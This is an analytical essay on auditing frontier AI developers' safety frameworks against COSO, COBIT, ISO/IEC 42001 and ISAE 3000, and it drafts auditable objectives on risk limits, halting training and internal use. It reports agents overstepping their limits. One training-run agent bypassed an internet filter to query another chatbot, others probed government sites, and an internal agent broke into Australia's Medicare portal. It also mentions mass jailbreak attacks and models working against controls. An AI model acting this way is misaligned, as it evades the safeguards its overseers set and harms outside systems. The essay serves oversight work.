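The developers' safety frameworks contain usable promises about raising concerns and informing the board, but no deadlines. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise a concern about a possible breach of the framework and commits the company to investigate. The board committee that oversees release decisions can also demand reports from leadership. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2025, was more detailed. Staff could report non-compliance anonymously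 to the Responsible Scaling Officer, complaints about that officer went to members of the board, and the officer regularly told the board about substantial cases. This addresses the weakness in Annex B, where concerns about management go to management. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

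An auditor can test some of these promises with ordinary sampling, which is rarely possible for model releases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. For each notification sampled, the auditor could ask when the company first recorded the incident, when someone with authority to notify the organisation learned of it, and when the organisation replied.

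Threshold results leave fewer records, and employees' concerns may leave none, so the auditor has to produce evidence by testing. With the board's permission, the auditor could file a test concern about a fictitious evaluation, or trigger a harmless alert on a Sunday night, and measure how long the concern or alert takes to reach someone who can stop the run.

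## What do all three catalogues leave out?

The catalogues give little guidance on whether a danger justifies stopping a run once an alert has reached someone who can stop it. Researchers have compared such catalogues with the needs of AI, but none of the three studies below covers COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 together.

### What researchers have compared

In February 2024, two months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues released an early comparison, *From COBIT to ISO 42001*. They examined how ready four frameworks were for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. From 16 candidates, they chose the four they judged to fully cover governance, risk management and compliance: COBIT 2019, ISO/IEC 42001, the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and a draft of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. COSO was not among the 16.

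The researchers divided a company's work into seven areas, such as incident response and staff training. In each area, they gave every framework a pass or a fail on three questions: whether it supports the use of language models, whether it addresses their risks, and whether it is ready for the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. They had ChatGPT-4 and Claude check the assessment, and started again if either model rejected it. Two independent experts then reviewed the result.

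| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (draft) | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

These scores come from the preprint. In the journal version, published that June, McIntosh and colleagues still ranked ISO/IEC 42001 highest for opportunities and COBIT closest to the AI Act.

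The low scores for risk are the most relevant here, but the marking was uneven. The researchers passed ISO/IEC 27001 on every opportunity because its controls are broad, even though it doesn't mention language models. On risks, they often failed a framework for being broad. One of ISO/IEC 42001's four passes on risk also looks doubtful. The preprint credits control A.7.2 with promoting security knowledge, but in ISO/IEC 42001 that control covers data for developing AI systems. The preprint cites the same number for staff awareness in ISO/IEC 27001, so the researchers may have confused the two standards.

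A bigger limitation is that the study is about companies that use language models. The risks it considers include misleading text, biased answers, leaked data and wrongly classified incidents. None of its seven areas covers whether a model could help someone kill large numbers of people. The study is reasonable evidence that the frameworks were vague about AI risks in 2024, but it provides little evidence about how well they would serve a frontier developer.

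*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question. This memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk and safety standards. These include ISO 31000, on general risk management, and ISO 14971, on medical devices. The memo excludes ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system, and it doesn't cover COSO or COBIT. Its findings are still useful because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to set risk criteria, assess risks against them and treat those that are too high.

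The memo finds that the standards and the developers' frameworks have nearly opposite weaknesses. Under the standards, a company should define risk, justify its criteria, search for risks systematically and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. But the standards are abstract and weren't written with frontier AI in mind. The developers' frameworks specify particular dangers and thresholds, and some use a quick early test to decide when a model needs a deeper one. But they rarely justify their thresholds, and it is unclear whether the same level in two fields, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, represents the same amount of risk.

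Many of the same researchers later wrote the broader *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which lists 39 unsolved problems. It classifies 19 as conflicts with established risk management, 12 as failures to apply what people already agree on, and eight as a lack of scientific consensus. An auditor can probably help most with the 12 where people already agree, because the company knows what it should be doing. Better wording in a catalogue would do little for the eight that lack scientific consensus, because they need research.

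*Open Problems* leaves out monitoring, record-keeping and reporting to keep its scope manageable. The three catalogues are strongest on these subjects, so a reader who relied only on the paper would underrate the catalogues.

A useful test of whether a catalogue leaves out a subject is whether a company could ignore the subject and still pass its audit. If it could, the catalogue has room for an objective on the subject, but somebody else has to write it. A missing entry alone doesn't prove a gap, because a defender could argue that all three catalogues can cover the subject anyway. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company add its own controls, COSO's principles apply to any objective that management sets, and a company can tailor COBIT to its circumstances.

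### How much risk is too much

Regulators in some older industries express acceptable risk in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues, in *Open Problems*, give two examples.

| Industry | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| American aviation | Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours |
| British nuclear power | A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable; below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable |

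The aviation limit is equivalent to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. An engineer can work backwards from this limit to decide how reliable each part of an aircraft must be. A common rule for risks between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" is to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, but what a model can do is only part of the risk. Suppose two developers each have a model that can help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The first offers its model to a hundred vetted laboratories, and the second to a hundred million people. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but the second is far more likely to be misused.

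Many developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which might be the world before AI, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems* warns that a moving baseline can hide a steady increase in risk. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

The three catalogues don't make clear how to combine different risks either. Some industries let a company accept one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. A developer might stretch this rule to justify a model that gives hackers more help but gives fewer biased answers. Most people would probably reject that trade, but none of the catalogues rules it out. They also don't settle whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe.

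Defenders can reply that all three publishers expect a company to address how much risk is acceptable. COSO has the company set risk tolerances, ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and COBIT makes the board responsible for directing how the company handles risk. Defenders can also say that no general catalogue could contain the right figure for acceptable risk, because the same text has to serve banks, hospitals and shops. ISO 31000 has no figure either. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit.

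This reply is fair to the publishers but doesn't help the auditor. A developer could state in writing that it accepts a 5% chance each year of an incident that kills a million people. It would then have a risk criterion, as clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and a release that met this criterion would give an auditor no grounds for a finding. The catalogues therefore leave the limit for someone else to set. In aviation a regulator sets it, but at a frontier developer management usually does.

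A stronger objection is that nobody can calculate such a risk for AI. Aviation has a long record of flights and accidents, while there is no record of the worst AI disasters, and a precise figure could give false confidence. That is a good reason not to demand a number as exact as aviation's. But *Open Problems* also describes methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. One, common in climate planning, is to test each option against many possible futures and favour options that do tolerably well in most of them.

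A developer could also adopt a rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as "If the evaluations cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the company treats the model as having crossed it." An auditor can test this by looking for inconclusive results and checking what the company did next. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in August, when it tightened its safeguards before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

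ISO/IEC 42001 partly fills this gap by requiring an impact assessment. A developer that ignored harm to society altogether would fail the audit, but the standard doesn't limit what harm the company may accept after assessing it.

### Who can move the limit

Even a good limit is of little use if a company can relax it when it becomes inconvenient. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

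A simplified case shows how such a change affects an audit. In January, a developer's policy requires it to pause training if its safeguards are inadequate. In February, the developer adds an exception for when a competitor is close behind. From January through March, the safeguards are inadequate, a competitor is close behind, and training continues. An auditor would report a serious failure for January and nothing for March, although the model is equally dangerous in both months.

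A company can have legitimate reasons to change a safety commitment. If one careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the pause may only put less careful companies in the lead. Developers also learn things that make old commitments look wrong. Ziosi and colleagues note in *Open Problems* that existing frameworks tell companies both to set objectives early and to keep revising them. They say this tension is worse with frontier AI, because a company may not know enough at the start to set good objectives. The paper recommends settling on a few first principles, so that the company doesn't respond to every surprise ad hoc.

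Competition can also weaken control objectives. If every developer is allowed to relax its rules when a rival is close, a tight race could lead them all to do so, and each could cite the others as justification.

Companies can revise objectives in finance too, but outsiders define the most important one: a listed company must produce reliable accounts under published accounting rules. If its controls can't achieve that, management can't loosen the definition of "reliable". Safety objectives at a frontier developer mostly lack such an external definition.

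The catalogues do have some useful guidance on how to make a change. COSO and COBIT cover board oversight, COSO also covers the assessment of significant changes, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 covers policy review. A developer whose chief executive deleted a safety commitment without telling the board or updating any controls would probably fall short on several of these points.

A developer that openly weakened a safety commitment with its board's approval would pass an audit against all three catalogues, because they cover how a company makes such decisions and leave the content of the commitment to the company. An auditor who wanted to limit the content too would have to propose an objective, such as "The company weakens no safety commitment without the board's written approval, and the weaker version does not apply to any model already in training."

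The second half of that objective matters more, because it stops a company from rewriting a rule to suit a model that is about to break it. An auditor would test this half by comparing the date of each revision with the dates of the latest evaluation results. The company might have to keep a bad rule for several months, but it could reduce that risk by allowing an exception if someone independent of the launch agrees that the old rule was mistaken.

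### Harm before release

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter meant to stop it from looking up outside websites, and sent questions to another company's chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. ("Inference" means running a model that has already been trained.) The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

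Sending questions to a chatbot does little harm, if any, but it happened during training, before any release committee would have seen the model. COBIT's BAI07, the best entry for a release review, applies when finished software is about to go live. An unfinished payroll program does nothing until someone runs it, but a developer may train an agent by letting it act, so the agent can do damage before it is finished.

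Internal use is a related problem. *Open Problems* points out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than how they approve releases. Some researchers it cites suspect that many companies have no real procedure for approving internal use. That may be less true now, since OpenAI says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use.

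In one respect, internal use is easier to assess than a public release. Ziosi and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison, note that a company knows the purpose and setting of its internal deployments, whereas a general-purpose model sold to the public has no single intended use. A developer can list the staff who will use the model, the systems it can reach and the tasks it will do, so an auditor has more to check than a general statement about millions of customers.

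The catalogues' defenders have a good case on this gap. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an AI system's whole life cycle, and its impact assessment must consider the consequences of both development and use. COSO's principles apply equally to training runs and payments. In COBIT's BAI07, an auditor can replace "live use" with "internal use" and keep nearly everything else, including the acceptance tests and their pass criteria.

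For internal use, the gap is mostly one of wording, because somebody decides on a particular day to let staff use the model. The gap is more serious for training, which can run for weeks while the model changes. An approval on the first day covers a model that doesn't yet have the abilities that might cause trouble. The developer would have to choose when to review the model again, perhaps each time the amount of computation doubles, and none of the catalogues provides a rule for choosing.

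An auditor might propose the objective "No model in training gets access to tools until someone outside the team has tested its isolation, and the run stops if a later test fails." This objective would cover much of the September incident. But the test would have to include the kind of lookup the agent used, which a tester who tried only ordinary web addresses might have missed.

*Open Problems* suggests that developers could learn from the rules for dangerous biological agents, research reactors and new medical devices. These safety rules apply in the laboratory, long before anyone has a product to sell. These fields would be a better model for training runs than the software projects for which companies normally use COBIT.

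### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

OpenAI could pause its models in September because it controlled the computers they ran on. A trained model is largely a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief steals them, the developer can't pause the copies.

The remedies in the catalogues work best when the company still controls the system. COBIT's incident process aims to restore normal service. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to correct a failure and its cause. In COSO's 2026 paper, the company whose contract tool got worse went back to the old version within a day. But when a developer has published a dangerous model, going back to the old version changes only what runs on the developer's own servers. Finding the cause may make the next model safer, but it doesn't affect the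 copies other people already have.

*Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, reviews guidance that has the same limitation. Under that guidance, developers should add safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model if a risk proves unacceptable. But a model is harder to recall than a car, which is a physical object with a registered owner, because copies of the model file can be on thousands of computers whose owners don't want to give them up.

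Most safeguards also stop working on a stolen copy of a model. *Open Problems* sorts safeguards by where they act, and where a safeguard acts largely determines whether it still works after a theft.

| Where the safeguard acts | Example | Would it still work on a copied model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the model | A filter or monitor on the developer's servers | No, because whoever runs the copy can leave it out |
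| In the model's behaviour | Training the model to refuse, or to "unlearn" a dangerous skill | Often not, because further training can bring the skill back |
| In the training data | Removing detailed text on dangerous pathogens | Perhaps, for complex scientific knowledge |

The last row is the most hopeful, because *Open Problems* cites early evidence that developers can reliably keep a model from learning a complex subject by filtering its training data, though this seems to work less well for simple tendencies such as rudeness. This agrees with an old rule in product safety, which puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions for users last. However, filtering is expensive and error-prone, and someone with a copy of the model could try to teach it the missing material.

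These differences should affect what an auditor asks for before a release. If a developer plans to publish the weights, an evaluation with the filters switched on is nearly irrelevant. An auditor could propose the objective "The company publishes a model's weights only if it would accept the risk with every removable safeguard removed." This is demanding, and some companies would object that it ignores the benefits of open models, which outside researchers can study and small firms can adapt. The company could weigh those benefits when it decides what risk to accept, but it shouldn't count on safeguards that any user can delete.

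Theft is partly a security problem, which the catalogues address more fully. COBIT has an objective for managing security, COSO covers general controls over technology, and ISO has a separate information security standard with a long history of certification. All of these can make theft less likely. A defender could add that a company may take account of irreversible harm when it estimates consequences under ISO/IEC 42001.

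None of the entries in the earlier sections requires stronger evidence before a step the company can't reverse than before one it can. COBIT's emergency procedure even allows full authorisation after a change, which is sensible only if someone can still undo the change. A developer could satisfy the catalogues while using the same form, committee and tests for publishing a model's weights as for putting a small update on its own servers.

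The developers' own frameworks pay more attention to this. Ziosi and colleagues, in the 2025 comparison, report that both OpenAI and Meta listed "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the conditions for covering a risk. This condition determines which risks a framework covers, so it isn't yet a rule about how much evidence a release needs. But it shows that an auditor who asked for such a rule would be applying an idea developers already know.

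### Controls without a track record

An experienced auditor can usually tell whether an accounting control is well designed. Companies have for generations required two signatures on large payments, and auditors know roughly which frauds this stops. *Open Problems* notes that many safeguards for frontier AI are only a few years old and that some have no sustained record in real use. The existing record can be discouraging. Participants in one public competition, reported in 2025, produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

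This weakens the test of design. Suppose a developer's objective is "The company's models give no real help to anyone making a dangerous pathogen", and its control is a filter that checks every request. The logs show that the filter checked every request for a year, so the control passes its test of operating effectiveness. To pass the test of design, the filter must also be good enough to meet the objective, and nobody may know whether it is. Finding out could take a research team several months, whereas an accountant can answer the same question about a financial control in an afternoon.

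The catalogues also take for granted that the system under control won't itself work against the control, although an AI model might.

Defenders of the catalogues can answer that auditors have always dealt with people who try to get round controls. COSO's principle 8 requires companies to consider possible fraud, and its list of limitations includes collusion among staff. ISO/IEC 42001 warns that controls may not have the effect a company intended. An auditor could extend principle 8 from dishonest employees to hostile users and misbehaving models by changing a few words, so the existing entries are a good start.

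A developer could satisfy principle 8 as COSO wrote it by studying staff fraud in detail, without ever asking who or what might try to defeat its safeguards. The auditor would need to add an objective such as "Before the company relies on a safeguard, people who did not build it try to defeat it, and the company records how often they succeed."

The success rate would be better evidence for the auditor than a log of completed checks. *Open Problems* reports that such exercises regularly miss weaknesses that appear after release, so the rate would still be a lower limit on the danger. The auditor would therefore need the same records of the testers' effort as for a capability evaluation.

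## Where can the missing objectives come from, and would an auditor accept them?

Anyone can write a control objective, but an auditor can't give a formal opinion against just any sentence. When accountants report on something other than a company's accounts, such as its carbon emissions or data security, they follow assurance standards, which require them to check the audit criteria before taking the job. The main international standard is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

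### What makes criteria suitable

ISAE 3000 names five characteristics of suitable criteria. The failing examples in the table are invented.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The results help the report's intended users make decisions | "Every release form carries the current company logo." |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could reasonably affect those decisions | "A model is safe to release if it does badly in the biology exam." |
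| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "The evaluators try hard enough." |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | "The auditor counts only the test results that management considers typical." |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the results | "The model scores below 0.4 on index K7", with no explanation of the index |

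The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, such as a developer's board, its customers or a regulator. They must also be able to read the criteria, either in a public source or in the report.

In the United States, the equivalent rules come from the AICPA, the professional body for certified public accountants. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an earlier version listed four attributes: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. The AICPA based its replacement, in force since 2017, on ISAE 3000, so an auditor would probably reach the same answer under either set of rules. "Measurability" and "reliability" both exclude criteria that depend on who applies them. The IAASB rejects "vague descriptions of expectations".

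If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, the auditor can't accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor who discovers the problem during the engagement must consider withdrawing. If the auditor stays, they must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one. But the auditor may still report on any part of the subject that has suitable criteria, as long as readers won't mistake this for a report on the whole.

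The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them after a transparent process and they are relevant to what the users need to know. It calls these "established" criteria. An auditor has to examine any other criteria more closely, including those a company wrote specifically for the engagement.

### The catalogues and the developers' own frameworks

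COSO has the strongest case for acceptance because the AICPA's earlier rules named COSO's criteria as suitable for evaluating internal control over financial reporting. ISO also has a good claim to be a recognised body with an open process. An auditor would want to check how widely ISACA consulted on the edition of COBIT in use.

However, criteria established for one purpose can be unsuitable for another. COSO's framework helps investors decide whether to trust a company's accounts. For a regulator judging whether a developer should have released a model, all three catalogues are incomplete. They don't specify how much risk is too much, which would surely affect the regulator's decision.

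An auditor could still use any of them to answer a narrower question, such as whether the company has a working process for approving releases. The auditor would then have to explain in the report that it doesn't cover whether the approved models were safe enough.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has a problem with availability, because the company writes its own risk criteria and doesn't have to publish them. Without the criteria, a reader learns very little from the statement that "the company treated every risk that exceeded its criteria". The auditor can easily fix this by printing the criteria in the report.

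Developers' safety frameworks are relevant and specific, and the assurance standards don't forbid criteria written by the company under audit. But only some of the frameworks' typical commitments are reliable in the IAASB's sense. Anthropic's commitment to publish its Risk Reports on schedule meets that test, because any two auditors who compare the dates will agree on whether it did so. OpenAI's commitment to safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" a risk isn't reliable unless OpenAI defines "sufficiently" in advance. If a filter blocks 91% of dangerous requests, one auditor's expert may call that sufficient and another's may not.

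Neutrality is harder to judge, because a company can choose its thresholds with its next model in mind. The report could also mislead, because many readers would take "The developer complied with its safety framework" to mean that the developer's models are safe. Under ISAE 3000, criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they result in a misleading report. The auditor would need to state prominently who wrote the framework and what it leaves out.

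The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. This suggests that a board committee, a regulator or a group of large customers could set the criteria, which would avoid the dispute over whether the company or the auditor should do so.

### What the laws and the accord would add

Since the IAASB presumes that criteria in law are suitable, legislation is an obvious place to look for the missing objectives.

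The EU's Code of Practice has a fair claim to be established because independent experts drafted it over several rounds of outside comment, though it isn't itself a law. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the development and use of a model as well as its release. Signatories must explain and justify how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. An auditor could fault a signatory that gave no justification or went ahead after judging a risk unacceptable. The Code improves the reasoning behind each company's risk limit, but the company still sets that limit itself.

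California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer could write that it follows one of the catalogues, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor could then hold it to that. But the law requires the developer to describe its approach, so an auditor could more easily fault it for leaving the subject out than for adopting few standards. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

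Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the review of safeguards before a developer deploys a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers. The law therefore fills part of the gap on internal use. It requires the developer to describe its approach to thresholds but not to choose any particular level.

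The audit provisions are the most detailed in any of these sources. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The report must describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. That last point would cover the junior reviewer who signs a form without the power to delay a launch. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

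The Illinois Act limits the audit to its section on frameworks and transparency, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in another section, so an auditor could do everything the law requires without checking whether the developer met those deadlines.

It is also unclear whether the presumption of suitability covers the text a company writes under the ten headings. An auditor can safely presume that the headings themselves are suitable, because the Illinois legislature wrote them. But if a framework promises only to "mitigate serious risks appropriately", the auditor has a legal duty to report on compliance with a sentence that different auditors would apply differently. The Act calls for audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, so a careful firm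 would ask the developer to make the sentence more precise before accepting the job. The firm could also decline, since the law requires the developer to hire an auditor but doesn't require any particular firm to accept.

A developer may eventually be able to meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules instead, if the state designates federal rules that require equivalent audits and incident reports. The White House accord of September 2026 is unlikely to qualify. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary document with no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance.

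The accord's internal controls are meant to monitor models during training as well as deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and the possibility that a model will hack into systems in unintended ways. It sets no technical standards for what the outside auditor must test.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai's reading of the accord is correct, though she runs Schellman, which issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and would profit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors.

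The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Whether those meetings follow a transparent process will matter to auditors, because the IAASB treats criteria that recognised experts develop through such a process differently from criteria "developed collectively by a group" without one. If six companies agree on a text in private, auditors will have to examine it nearly as closely as a single company's framework.

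The developments since the accord have not supplied the missing objectives. The new federal Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If that period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

The AICPA also has a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents. Assessors repeat the tests every quarter, which suits a product that changes often. But business risk is the risk to a company that uses the agent, so an auditor couldn't assume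 that the criteria cover a model's potential to help someone make a weapon.

### ISO/IEC 42001 under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't satisfy European law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to have a quality management system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate standard for this purpose, prEN 18286. Once the European Commission formally cites such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have that status.

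Certifiers treat checking compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act and certifying to ISO/IEC 42001 as different jobs. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes an Article 17 check for high-risk biometric systems, which BSI launched in October 2026 in addition to its existing ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The check is a pilot until BSI gets official status as an assessor under the Act. The EU has moved the deadline for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

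However, the European standard is unlikely to fill the gaps at a frontier developer. It concerns the quality of systems for particular high-risk uses, while the Code of Practice addresses a different part of the Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that sold a recruitment tool might need both, but the tool's quality system wouldn't set criteria for when to stop training the underlying model.

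### How far to trust the auditor's conclusion

Even with good criteria, two audits can deserve different amounts of trust. One auditor may have read only what the company handed over, while another interviewed staff and searched the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
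| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit under the Illinois law might come close to AAL-2, because the auditor sees unredacted material and has to assess company-wide controls. That depends on how strictly the developer restricts access.

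The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings but don't specify which standard the company should be audited against. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company followed a reckless policy without making the public any safer.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against its stated safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. But the company writes its own policies, the regulations mostly let it set the limits, and it isn't obvious who decides what best practice is when the industry is a handful of competitors. They also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, which is a real danger if a developer can train a model on the tests it has to pass.

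It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would address much of Desai's complaint about qualifications and independence. But the PCAOB regulates how auditors work, while the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that American companies' accounts must follow. Frontier AI would need a counterpart to both, and the second is harder to create because it would have to define "safe enough".

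### Three objectives in auditable form

An auditor who can't wait for such a body could draft the missing objectives from existing material. Here are three, with invented time limits.

**Risk threshold.** "The company releases a model only if its own team and an outside team each estimate that the model's yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe is below a limit the board published before testing began."

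**Halting training.** "The company stops a training run within one hour of any event on its published list of triggers, and restarts it only after someone outside the training team has approved the restart in writing."

**Internal use.** "No employee or automated system uses a new model, except to evaluate it, until a reviewer outside the model's team has approved the users, tools and purposes. The model's actual use then stays within that approval."

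| | Risk threshold | Halt to training | Internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk; the EU Code's rule on acceptable risk; the board for the number | The EU Code's rule on acceptable risk; the accord's controls during training | Illinois' required subjects on internal use |
| Evidence | The dated limit, both estimates with their workings, the release record | Alerts, computer logs that show when each run stopped, restart approvals | The approval, and a log of every account and tool that used the model |
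| Test | Compare the dates, then compare both estimates with the limit | Match every trigger to a stop time, and stage a harmless trigger | Compare the whole log with the approval |
| Still rests on expert judgement | The limit and both estimates | Which events belong on the list, and whether it is safe to restart | Whether the approved uses are safe |

An auditor could probably accept the objective on internal use today. If the reviewer approved 300 people and the log lists 304 accounts, any auditor would find the same four unapproved accounts. The objective avoids the Illinois law's word "extensively" because auditors could disagree over whether use by forty researchers is extensive. It instead covers all use outside evaluation, which is stricter and will annoy engineers who want to try a new model on the day it finishes training.

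The approval has to be specific, though. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal agent researching medical spending, and a reviewer might well have approved that purpose. If the list of approved tools had said only "internet access", the agent could have reached the portal without breaking the rule. The reviewer should have to name the outside systems the model may contact, or at least the actions it may take on them.

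The objective on halting training is nearly as easy to test. Suppose the auditor finds 20 triggers in a year. The company stopped 18 runs within the hour, one after six hours, and one not at all because the alert arrived on a Sunday. The two failures are a clear finding, and the auditor has enough records to check whether failures are more common on weekends. The auditor also needs the staged trigger, because an event the monitoring system missed would leave no alert to match.

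In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run in which an agent got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Under this objective, the auditor would compare the time of the first question with the time of the stop. The auditor would also need to know whether such lookups were on the list. The list might not be neutral, because a company could fill it with events that never happen. To reduce that risk, the board committee could approve the list, and the company could be required to add a trigger after every incident that the list did not cover.

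The risk threshold is the hardest of the three. Illinois defines catastrophe, with casualty and damage figures similar to California's, but no source gives an acceptable probability. Suppose the board chooses 1 in 100,000 a year. The company's team estimates 1 in 500,000 and the outside team estimates 1 in 20,000. The company can't release the model, and the auditor can confirm this without deciding which team is right.

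The second estimate lets an auditor check whether the experts disagree, but both estimates could still be wrong. Two teams that share an optimistic assumption will both approve the model. The auditor could therefore accept the objective as a criterion for the company's procedure, but should conclude only that both teams estimated the risk to be below the limit. An opinion that the risk was actually below the limit would fail the reliability test, because another pair of teams might give very different figures. If the experts refuse to estimate such a probability, the company could use a rule for inconclusive evaluations, like the one OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra.

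None of the three objectives is established in the IAASB's sense, so an auditor would want the intended users to acknowledge in writing that the criteria suit their purposes. The board committee could give that acknowledgement at once. In time, a recognised body could publish the wording for comment. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is now doing this with its revised criteria for SOC 2 reports, which are open for public comment until 15 January 2027.

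A consultation like that could settle the one-hour limit or the meaning of "internal use", but it would be an odd way to choose between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, because accountants have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.
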